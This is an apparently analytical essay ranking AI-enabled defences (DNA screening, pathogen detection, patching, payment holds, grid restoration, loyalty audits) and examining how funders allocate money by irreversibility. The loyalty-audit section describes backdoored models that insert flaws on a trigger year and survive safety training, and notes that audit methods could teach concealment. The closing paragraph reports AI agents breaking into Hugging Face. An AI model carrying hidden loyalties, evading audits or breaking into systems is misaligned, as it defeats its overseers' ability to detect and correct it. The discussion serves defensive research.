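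Incentives limit screening more than a lack of AI does. Free programs already check sequences cheaply. Checking customers costs more, but IFP cites a study in which AI cut that cost from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer. A company pays for its own screening, however, while the benefit goes mostly to everyone else. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Others may screen without advertising it.

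IFP would prefer some of that secrecy. Suppose 80 percent of suppliers screen, and each catches 90 percent of dangerous orders. An attacker who picks a supplier at random has a 28 percent chance of getting an order through, and the attempt may alert the police, but an attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen can order from those. In IFP's own model, which includes deterrence and repeated attempts, raising coverage from 10 to 20 percent achieves almost nothing, but the benefits grow quickly above 50 to 60 percent. IFP aims for more than 80 percent by 2030.

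On November 5, 2026, the White House made DNA screening compulsory for part of the American market. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that scientists with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more DNA letters. Under the policy, benchtop machines, which print DNA inside a laboratory, must block any job that an approved screening program hasn't authorized. The rules take full effect in October 2027. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from uncertified suppliers.

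The policy has other gaps. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report on the policy, Wang (2026) quotes the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who warned that an attacker could order many short pieces from different suppliers and join them together. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University was concerned about the benchtop machines already in use, which the policy doesn't cover. But in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) argues that American rules may spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

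Even funders of DNA screening doubt that it will stay effective. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, describe the plans of Sentinel Bio, a charity that supports DNA security. They accept that screening only gene-length orders is not enough, because new methods can assemble genomes from short pieces, and that AI agents may get past many current checks. Sentinel Bio is funding better screening methods but would give the whole approach lower priority if it stopped working. A planner should therefore value screening partly because it gives slower defenses time to arrive.

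### Finding a new pathogen and whoever made it

Most medical tests detect only the pathogens they were designed to detect. Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, such as a city's wastewater, so it can reveal a virus nobody has seen before. One warning sign is a sequence that makes up a larger share of the sample each week. Some people have already caught the disease by then, but defenders may still have time to prevent most of the deaths.

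The alarm comes earlier if the laboratory reads more fragments. Suppose software needs ten fragments of a new virus to notice it, and one fragment in 100 million comes from the virus when 1 percent of the city is infected. Reading 1 billion fragments would reveal the virus at that point, while reading 10 billion would reveal it when only 0.1 percent of the city is infected. If infections double every three days, the larger sample brings the alarm forward by ten days. (The figures are invented.)

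AI can help recognize unfamiliar sequences. One project in IFP's *The Launch Sequence* (2025), a collection of proposals for preparing for advanced AI, would generate the data that AI needs to detect new outbreaks reliably. Its author, Simon Grimm, has since worked on expanding such sequencing at the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a pathogen-detection project. But someone still has to collect the samples, pay for the sequencing and act on an alarm. A workshop summary from the Center for Global Security Research (CGSR, 2026) described the technologies for strong biological deterrence and defense as "now largely available", but noted that the United States hadn't yet combined them into a layered system.

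Investigators can trace an engineered organism only after someone has found it. Software can learn to recognize the habits of people who assemble DNA, such as reusing the same parts and methods. In a 2020 contest, competitors trained programs on DNA constructs from more than 1,300 laboratories. The best entry included the right laboratory among its ten guesses about 95 percent of the time. But the scientists who made those constructs had shared them openly and weren't trying to hide their identity, as an attacker would.

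A list of ten laboratories also doesn't prove who was responsible. The FBI took almost seven years to name Bruce Ivins as the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters, and a National Research Council committee later concluded that the science alone couldn't establish where the anthrax came from. Tracing can't save the victims of the first attack, but it can help the police prevent a second one. It may also deter people who fear being caught, which includes most governments but not a group that wants to claim responsibility.

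Official interest in tracing is growing. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) made AI the program's sixteenth technology priority and called for investment in AI for disease surveillance and forensics.

### Repairing software, and getting anyone to install the repair

An AI that repairs software reads the code, tries inputs that might break it, writes a correction and tests whether the program still works. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, finished a contest in August 2025 in which seven AI systems found 54 planted flaws in widely used software and patched 43 of them. Each task cost about $152 on average. Models have improved a lot since then.

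Two projects in *The Launch Sequence* would do this on a large scale. Operation Patchlight would use advanced AI to find flaws, with the aim of giving defenders an advantage. The Great Refactor would automatically harden important open-source code against memory errors, in which a program reads or changes memory it shouldn't. By January 2026, Herbie Bradley, who wrote the Great Refactor proposal, had grants to explore founding a nonprofit for the work, according to IFP's call for more projects.

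But getting a patch installed may be harder than writing it. Microsoft released a fix for a serious Windows flaw in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disrupt at least 81 of the 236 NHS trusts in England, because many computers didn't have the fix or ran versions of Windows too old to get it automatically. The NotPetya attack used the flaw again in June.

Organizations with less money and fewer specialists tend to fall behind on cybersecurity. In a World Economic Forum survey published in January 2025, 35 percent of small organizations considered their cyber resilience inadequate, seven times the share in 2022, while the share among large organizations had nearly halved. AI that is better at finding software flaws could widen this gap if banks repair their systems within days while rural hospitals take months. Attackers can study a new patch to learn what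 it fixes, then look for organizations that haven't installed it.

Moulange thinks this third step, getting a tool into use, is the most neglected of the three. He complains about researchers who announce that a new AI tool will speed up vaccine development without asking whether vaccine developers need it or whether it is better than what they already use. He advises checking that defenders want a tool, giving them early versions to practice with, and measuring how much it helps. He would like randomized trials with expert defenders, similar to those that test whether AI helps novices in a laboratory.

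A tool that installs patches everywhere by itself needs far more authority than one that only proposes them. A single bad update can crash millions of computers, as the CrowdStrike outage showed. Sending each patch to a few machines first limits that danger, but it leaves the rest exposed for a little longer.

### Holding a payment and restarting a grid

Payment monitoring compares each transfer with the customer's usual behavior and holds suspicious ones while someone checks. It works because theft is easiest to undo before settlement. Since October 2024, British law has let banks hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

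The hold has to be short because most of the payments it catches are honest. Suppose a bank handles a million transfers a day, 100 of them fraudulent, and its software catches 90 percent of the frauds while wrongly flagging one honest transfer in a thousand. It would hold 90 fraudulent payments and about 1,000 honest ones, including perhaps someone's deposit on a house. Better AI could reduce the false alarms, but banks also need staff to call customers, and they need information from other banks about where the money is going. The monitoring program needs authority only to pause a payment, not to confiscate it. Criminals gain little from the software, although they can send small transfers to learn what triggers it.

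Grid restoration planning starts from the damage rather than the attack. After a complete blackout, engineers have to reconnect customers in small steps, because the grid can collapse again if they add too many at once. Planning software can work out thousands of reconnection sequences in advance and find a new one when part of the network is gone. In 2018, DARPA had engineers practice restarting a small grid on Plum Island, New York, while a mock enemy attacked its computers.

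This planning can prevent irreversible harm if power returns before hospitals run out of generator fuel. AI can help utilities decide which spare transformers to buy and where to store them, though it can't replace a destroyed one. The same analysis would show an attacker which substations the country can't do without, so utilities need to keep it secret. Engineers can keep making the final decisions, with the software only advising them.

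### Looking for hidden loyalties

Loyalty audits would check whether an AI system secretly serves someone other than its official users. Auditors can test the model in many situations, search its training data, or examine its internal workings. A successful audit would reveal a secret loyalty before a takeover, while people can still correct the system.

In March 2025, Anthropic described an exercise in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. An earlier Anthropic experiment suggests that a loyalty could be much harder to find if it appeared only under particular conditions. Researchers trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't remove the behavior.

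Passing an audit is weak evidence that an AI system is loyal. Forethought's *Our research* warns of military robots that could pass their security tests and later stage a coup. *The Launch Sequence* includes a proposal for the US Defense Department to lead exercises in which one team hides such behavior in a model and another tries to find it.

AI research is a bottleneck for auditing models for hidden loyalties, unlike for most of the other services. Access is another bottleneck, because the head of an AI company is the person most able to plant a loyalty and can also keep auditors away from the model's internals. Auditors need read-only access to almost everything. Even with that limit, their methods could help someone practice hiding a loyalty until no test finds it.

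The table gives short answers to the four questions for all seven services. The answers are judgments.

| Service | When it acts | Main bottleneck | Use to attackers | Authority it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Before the attack | Suppliers that don't screen | Low, if the details stay private | To hold an order |
| Detecting new pathogens | After release, but before most deaths | Sampling, sequencing and response | Low | To raise an alarm |
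| Tracing engineered organisms | After the attack, except for deterrence | Data and standards of proof | Low | To advise investigators |
| Patching software flaws | Before the attack | Installing the patches | High | To propose patches, or much more if it installs them |
| Delaying suspicious payments | Before settlement | Staff and shared information | Low | To pause a payment |
| Planning grid restoration | After the attack, but before most deaths | Transformers, fuel and crews | High if the plans leak | To advise engineers |
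| Auditing AI for hidden loyalties | Before a takeover | Research and access to models | Moderate | To read but not change a model |

AI is the main bottleneck for only one of the seven services. It is even more clearly not the bottleneck for air filters and ultraviolet lamps, which act early and are of little use to attackers, but need factories and installers more than software. Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) searched for physical preparedness measures like these in *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*. Someone who takes irreversibility seriously may therefore decide to spend the next dollar on something other than an AI service.

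### What other lists put first

RAND has published two lists of ways to prevent AI-enabled biological attacks. For the first, in September 2025, Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development*, collected proposals from earlier reports and organized them by the steps in creating a biological threat with AI. They then judged each one by how feasible it was and how much difference it would make. Dettman and colleagues recommended developing seven strategies:

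- removing dangerous knowledge from AI models
- filtering what users put into biological design tools and what they get out
- building AI agents that work on biosecurity
- paying people to report safety weaknesses
- enforcing existing controls on materials and equipment
- improving disease surveillance and the tracing of attacks
- checking the records behind a design before a company makes the DNA

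RAND's August 2026 report expanded the list to nine. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* describes their aims as managing access to dangerous information, disrupting access to materials, detecting misuse early, and deterring attackers. The RAND report treats public health preparedness as a form of deterrence, presumably because a plague that hospitals can handle is less attractive as a weapon. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, also wants tiered access to the biological data most open to misuse, so that legitimate scientists can still use it.

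Both lists include only options within biology, so they can't show whether biology should get the money. Feasibility and impact are similar to r, the term in the allocation formula for how much the next dollar reduces risk.

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) chose applications by how much they could reduce existential risk, which comes closer to ranking by permanent loss. It put three groups first: tools that help people foresee problems, tools that help groups cooperate, and tools aimed at specific risks. The last group includes DNA screening, disease surveillance, automated AI safety research, and much better information security. Cyber defense is on the list because it could keep powerful AI models from spreading to people who would misuse them, not because ordinary hacking threatens humanity.

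Forethought also argued that speeding up a protective tool even slightly can matter a great deal if the tool then arrives before the danger it protects against. It warned that for some tools the main barrier will be poor design, lack of trust, or institutions that aren't ready, rather than AI.

*The Launch Sequence* used a different test, whether the market would build something fast enough by itself. Only one of its seven original security projects, pathogen detection, was mainly biological. The others included software repair, data center security and the search for hidden behavior in AI models. When IFP called for more projects in January 2026, it put more emphasis on biology, asking for ways to disinfect indoor air, nasal sprays that block infection, and a clearinghouse to combine weak warning signs from DNA suppliers and AI companies.

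### Could AI make biology more dangerous first?

In *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026), Michael Dickens disputes the argument that humanity should build superintelligence quickly because it could end the threat of engineered plagues. He argues that nobody today knows how to make a pathogen that would kill everyone, but that another century of research might provide the knowledge. If AI compresses that century into ten years, the danger could arrive by 2036, even if every AI model refuses to help with weapons. The only way he sees to prevent this is for AI to control all of science, which would create a different danger.

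The weak point in his argument is the assumption that AI will speed up biological research but not the systems that manage its risks, as one commenter on the essay objected. The commenter pointed to cybersecurity, where even a short lead lets defenders patch the flaws that a new model can find. Another commenter agreed that defense should win in software but saw no assurance that it would in biology, where defenders might have to protect the whole ecosystem.

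A third commenter accepted much of the analysis but thought people could steer AI as well as speed it up or slow it down, for example by gathering data for biological monitoring. That could delay the danger, though probably not forever. Dickens's objection applies less to the services in this comparison than to AI-driven biology as a whole, because a program that checks DNA orders doesn't teach anyone how to make a virus. The same can't be said of protein design. His argument is a reason to build systems for screening, detection and air cleaning before spending heavily on general biological research in the name of defense.

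### The same seven services in two orders

The next table ranks the services by the expected damage that another $100 million a year would prevent, and then by the permanent loss it would prevent. The yearly damage is the chance of an attack multiplied by its cost. All the figures are invented, and the biological and cyber ones come from the earlier example. Amounts are in billions of dollars a year.

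| Service | Yearly damage | Permanent part | Reduction | All damage prevented | Permanent loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching software flaws | 100 | 5 | 3% | 3.0 (1st) | 0.15 (7th) |
| Screening DNA orders | 50 | 40 | 4% | 2.0 (2nd) | 1.6 (1st) |
| Delaying suspicious payments | 40 | 20 | 4% | 1.6 (3rd) | 0.8 (3rd) |
| Detecting new pathogens | 50 | 40 | 3% | 1.5 (4th) | 1.2 (2nd) |
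| Planning grid restoration | 10 | 5 | 6% | 0.6 (5th) | 0.3 (5th) |
| Tracing engineered organisms | 50 | 40 | 1% | 0.5 (6th) | 0.4 (4th) |
| Auditing AI for hidden loyalties | 10 | 10 | 2% | 0.2 (7th) | 0.2 (6th) |

Software patching moves the most, from first to last. DNA screening stays in the top two in both rankings, so a planner could fund it without deciding how much extra weight to give irreversible harm. This assumes the money can raise screening coverage past the point where IFP's model shows real benefits. If it can't, screening would fall in both rankings.

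Counting natural diseases raises the benefits of pathogen detection but not those of DNA screening. If natural pandemics cause as much expected damage as biological attacks, and detection reduces that damage by the same 3 percent, its benefits double to 3.0 for all damage and 2.4 for permanent loss. Detection would then tie for first place on all damage and rank first on permanent loss.

Payment delays rank third only because the table counts what victims lose. A planner who treats theft as a transfer of money would rank payment delays much lower in both orders. Grid restoration may deserve to rank above fifth on permanent loss, because shortening a long blackout prevents mostly permanent harm. If all of the 0.6 were permanent, grid restoration would rank fourth.

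Loyalty audits have the least certain rank. The table assumes a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of a takeover that does as much harm as the loss of 10 million lives, or $100 trillion. If the chance were one in 1,000, audits would prevent $2 billion of damage a year, all of it permanent, which would tie them for second on total damage and put them first on permanent loss. The 2 percent reduction assumed for audits is just as much of a guess.

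Software patching's low rank on permanent loss also depends on whose software is patched. Suppose the same $100 million goes only to hospitals, laboratories with dangerous sequences, and AI companies. Assume these organizations account for $40 billion of the $100 billion in yearly cyber damage and $4 billion of the $5 billion in permanent loss, and that thefts from them contribute a tenth of the biological risk. If patching cut all of this by 6 percent, it would prevent $2.7 billion of damage a year, slightly less than general patching, but $0.48 billion of permanent loss, about three times as much as general patching. Patching would still rank first on all damage and would rise from seventh to fourth on permanent loss.

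## Does actual spending follow irreversibility, and should it?

A funder who followed the irreversibility rule would put new money first into preventing pandemics and seizures of power. Large funders do pay for biodefense, but they rarely cite permanence as the reason, and the world spends far more on computer security.

### What the OpenAI Foundation pays for

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, has an AI resilience program that funds protection against harms AI makes more likely. In March 2026, Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* listed three areas for the program: biosecurity, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on children and young people. By June, the Foundation had added cyber defense. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* explained that the Foundation chose areas with "large, near-term risks and immediate impact".

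Those criteria cover the size of the damage, how soon it might happen and how much the money would help, but not whether people could repair the harm. That makes them closer to the allocation formula than to the irreversibility rule. Both approaches favor spending on biology. The irreversibility rule also supports spending on model safety, because people might never regain control of an AI system that escaped it. Research on young people is harder to justify by that rule, although a childhood can't be repeated.

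The Foundation's plans within each area follow the rule more closely than its reasons for choosing those areas do. In biology, it favors defenses that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. In cyber defense, it expects to help organizations that can't afford good protection, since large companies can pay for their own.

In June, the OpenAI Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in resilience grants, but Zaremba didn't say how much would go to each area. In late September, the Foundation's home page still linked to the June essay as its latest news on resilience.

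One later grant has a public amount. SecureBio, a nonprofit that looks for new pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs, received $17.2 million to cut the time between taking a sample and having a usable result from fourteen days to three. If infections double every three days, detecting an outbreak eleven days sooner means about one-thirteenth as many people are infected at that point.

Most of the speed should come from better transport, laboratory automation and data processing rather than new research. SecureBio's laboratory could already process more than 80 samples a week, but it had been running well below that because supplies were expensive. More money can therefore buy more protection almost immediately, at least until the laboratory is full. SecureBio says a system that could protect a whole country would need much more. Still, the grant is about thirty times the $570,000 listed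 for an earlier SecureBio early-warning project in Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*. (Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving.)

OpenAI has made a much larger commitment to cyber defense, promising $1 billion in September 2026 to help protect essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). American operators come first, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). A month earlier, the company had announced 14 grants in *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). One went to the Nuclear Threat Initiative for an international system to share warnings about biological threats from AI, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used*.

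The $1 billion is nominally 58 times the SecureBio grant, but it includes subsidized access to OpenAI's own models and products. The value of that discount depends on what OpenAI would otherwise charge, and some of the organizations may later become paying customers. SecureBio received money it can spend on flow cells, which are disposable parts for sequencing machines.

### Yearly budgets and long-term pledges

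The Foundation's largest pledge is $25 billion for AI resilience and curing diseases, with no deadline and no division between the two. It planned to spend at least $1 billion across all its programs in the year after March 2026. By early December, it had approved $1 billion in grant commitments within eight months and paid out hundreds of millions, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. Those commitments cover much more than defense. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets, nearly as much as all the resilience grants mentioned in June. Another $50 million went to 163 community nonprofits, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).

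The OpenAI Foundation could afford to give much more. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the Foundation held about $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025, a year in which it gave away about $41 million. American law requires private foundations to spend roughly 5 percent of their assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation isn't one, but 5 percent of its assets would be more than $8 billion. Nearly all of its wealth is a stake in OpenAI, which it couldn't sell quickly without lowering the price. It also needs more staff; in August, it called its team "still small" and was hiring for more than 20 roles.

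Governments have larger budgets, but they report them over different periods:

| Government | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | About £1.5 billion a year (2023 strategy) | £2.6 billion over three years, or about £870 million a year (2022 strategy) |
| United States | About $2.8 billion in 2024, for developing and stockpiling vaccines, drugs and supplies | About $2.9 billion in 2024, for the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA |

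Britain does not spend more on cyber than on biology, although comparing £2.6 billion for cyber with £1.5 billion for biology would suggest that it does. The British figures also aren't a perfect match, since the biology figure includes animal and plant diseases and the cyber figure includes replacing old government computers. The American figures leave out military programs and most research. Even so, neither government appears to treat biology as an afterthought.

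The large gap between information security and pandemic defense is in private spending. The research firm Gartner forecast that organizations worldwide would spend $213 billion on information security in 2025. Nothing similar exists for pandemic defense. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, asked donors for $3.5 billion over five years, or $700 million a year, and received pledges of about $1.5 billion at its main fundraising summit in 2022.

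Charities may soon have more to spend. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a projection by Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that new AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The projection depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public and covers giving to all causes, but 1 percent of it would be $400 million a year, about three times the resilience grants that the OpenAI Foundation was finalizing in June. If that money arrives, skilled staff and good projects will probably be scarcer than money.

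### Should the attacks happening now come first?

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned throughout the fall of 2026 that AI was changing cyberattacks. On November 3, Alexander Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of Linux, which runs most of the internet's servers, had patched more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited such flaws.

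Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The two reports may not conflict, because the agency said that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses rather than new ones. AI had made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. In December, the NCSC told all organizations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in AI had changed the risks they face.

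More frequent attacks raise p, the chance of an attack in the allocation formula. In the invented example, where a damaging cyber attack happened about once every two years, another $100 million of cyber defense prevented $0.1 billion of permanent loss a year, compared with $0.8 billion for biodefense. Such attacks would have to become eight times as common, or about four a year, for cyber defense to match biodefense. A planner who counts all damage would already prefer cyber defense, and more frequent attacks would strengthen that preference.

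A wave of attacks can also raise the return on particular defenses. The weaknesses are familiar, so the repairs are too. A campaign to help hospitals install overdue patches this winter could prevent delayed treatment and deaths, and it might be worth postponing a biodefense project by three months to pay for it. In the invented example, that delay would forgo a quarter of the project's yearly benefit, allowing $0.2 billion of permanent loss.

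A planner who prioritizes by irreversibility should also account for the chance of an attack from the start, so urgency refines the rule rather than overriding it. Reacting to whatever is rising also favors defenses against frequent attacks over defenses against rare ones. Cyberattacks are common enough for an agency to notice a trend within three months, but an engineered pandemic might give no statistical warning, so a funder who waited for a marked rise in biological attacks could act too late.

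### Who else would pay?

A company that buys better computer security protects its own sales and data, so it has a reason to spend. Cleaning the air in its offices also protects its employees' families, the passengers on their trains and everyone those people would have infected, but the company can't charge them for it. This is the case for directing public and charitable money to pandemic prevention even if cyberattacks are more common.

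Private buyers are especially likely to neglect the worst losses, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a DNA supplier is worth $500 million and has a 1 percent yearly chance of filling an order that leads to $50 billion of harm. Society should be willing to pay up to $500 million a year to remove that risk. Even if courts made the company pay everything it had, its expected loss would be only $5 million a year. Companies therefore neglect catastrophes partly because the harm is so large, which gives the irreversibility rule some support from ordinary economics.

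Governments could fill the gap, but they don't always. In 2022, after Covid had killed about a million Americans, the White House asked Congress for $88 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics, but Congress didn't approve it. The same year, the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that preparing for pandemics worldwide would take another $10.5 billion a year in international funding.

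Companies also underspend on cyber defense. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations exposed. The Synnovis attack showed that much of the harm can fall on patients rather than on the company. Even within a $213 billion market, hospitals, water companies and small towns can be as neglected as pandemic prevention. Zaremba's plan to help poorer organizations takes account of this neglect.

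A neglected domain is more likely to have cheap, effective measures left, but neglect doesn't guarantee them. Nobody spends much on stopping supervolcanoes, for example, because nobody knows how. A funder should ask what a particular project would achieve and whether someone else would pay for it anyway. The answers can justify moving money from a crowded biology project to a neglected hospital, but across whole domains they mostly support the same priorities as the rule.

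### Defenses that take years

A software company can sometimes fix a flaw in a day, but installing air filters and ultraviolet lamps in most of a country's buildings would take years. Supporters of early biodefense often conclude that the slower project should start first.

If the danger is constant, delaying a defense that takes years to build does no more harm than delaying an equally valuable one that takes months. Suppose one defense takes six months to build, another takes five years, and each would prevent $10 billion of damage a year once finished. Delaying either by a year means one more year without it, which costs $10 billion.

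The time a defense takes to build matters when defenders can wait for a warning. Suppose a new kind of attack will do $10 billion of damage a year, and defenders will learn about it one year before it begins. If they then start a defense that takes six months to build, it will be ready six months before the attack. If the defense takes five years, it will arrive four years late, after $40 billion of damage. They can postpone the quick defense until the warning, but they have to begin the slow one while they are still unsure that they need it. If the attack never comes, some of the money spent on it will be wasted.

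Defenders may get little warning even of cyberattacks. In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said of AI's effect on cyber defense that "the timeline is not years, it is months".

This argument can override the irreversibility rule only in deciding which projects start first. A large power transformer takes more than two years to arrive, while a government can buy a stockpile of masks within months if no pandemic is under way. A planner might therefore order the transformers first, even if the masks would prevent more permanent loss, and still give the masks the larger budget. If an attack could come without warning, the planner has no reason to postpone buying the masks.

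### Technology or institutions?

A more basic objection is that defensive technology already gets too much money compared with the political institutions that restrain attackers. Police catch criminals, treaties discourage governments from building weapons, and courts and legislatures can stop a president from seizing power. Detectors and air filters only limit the damage after someone has decided to attack.

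Funding for these institutions varies widely. Ord noted in *The Precipice* that the body supporting the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, had a yearly budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. The FBI, by contrast, spends more than $10 billion a year.

An institution that works in every domain can prevent as much damage as a more effective tool that works in only one. The earlier comparison of services assumed expected yearly damage of $210 billion from cyber, biological, financial, grid and takeover attacks together, of which $80 billion was permanent. If spending $100 million a year on investigators and courts reduced the damage in every domain by 1 percent, it would prevent $2.1 billion of damage, slightly more than the $2.0 billion that DNA screening would prevent. But it would prevent only half as much permanent loss,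 $0.8 billion against $1.6 billion, and would need a 2 percent reduction in every domain to match screening.

Money is much less certain to buy such a reduction than to buy air filters. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people in a weapons program. The treaty had no inspectors, and governments have never agreed to create any. More money for its small staff wouldn't have solved that problem. A determined terrorist group may also ignore every treaty and law, in which case defenders need defenses that work after deterrence has failed.

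A bank's tenth security product may be "overfunded", but it is hard to believe that biodefense is when SecureBio's laboratory was running well below capacity because it couldn't afford supplies.

The case for institutions is strongest against political takeover, where the attacker may control the police and the technology. Courts, independent journalists and outside inspectors have to be strong before the attempt, because the new ruler will try to weaken them. The irreversibility rule already favors preventing takeovers, but this argument means a planner should consider funding investigators, inspectors and election officials, and not only AI services and equipment.

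AI companies need outside inspectors too, but much of the money for this comes from the AI industry. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company brought in Redwood Research, a nonprofit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, to help investigate. Stan points out that if the next wave of such funding depends on AI companies' share prices, independent scrutiny of those companies will too. A fall in share prices could leave the inspectors short of money just when the companies were under pressure to cut their own safety spending. Governments could avoid that by paying for inspections from taxes or from a mandatory fee on every large AI developer.
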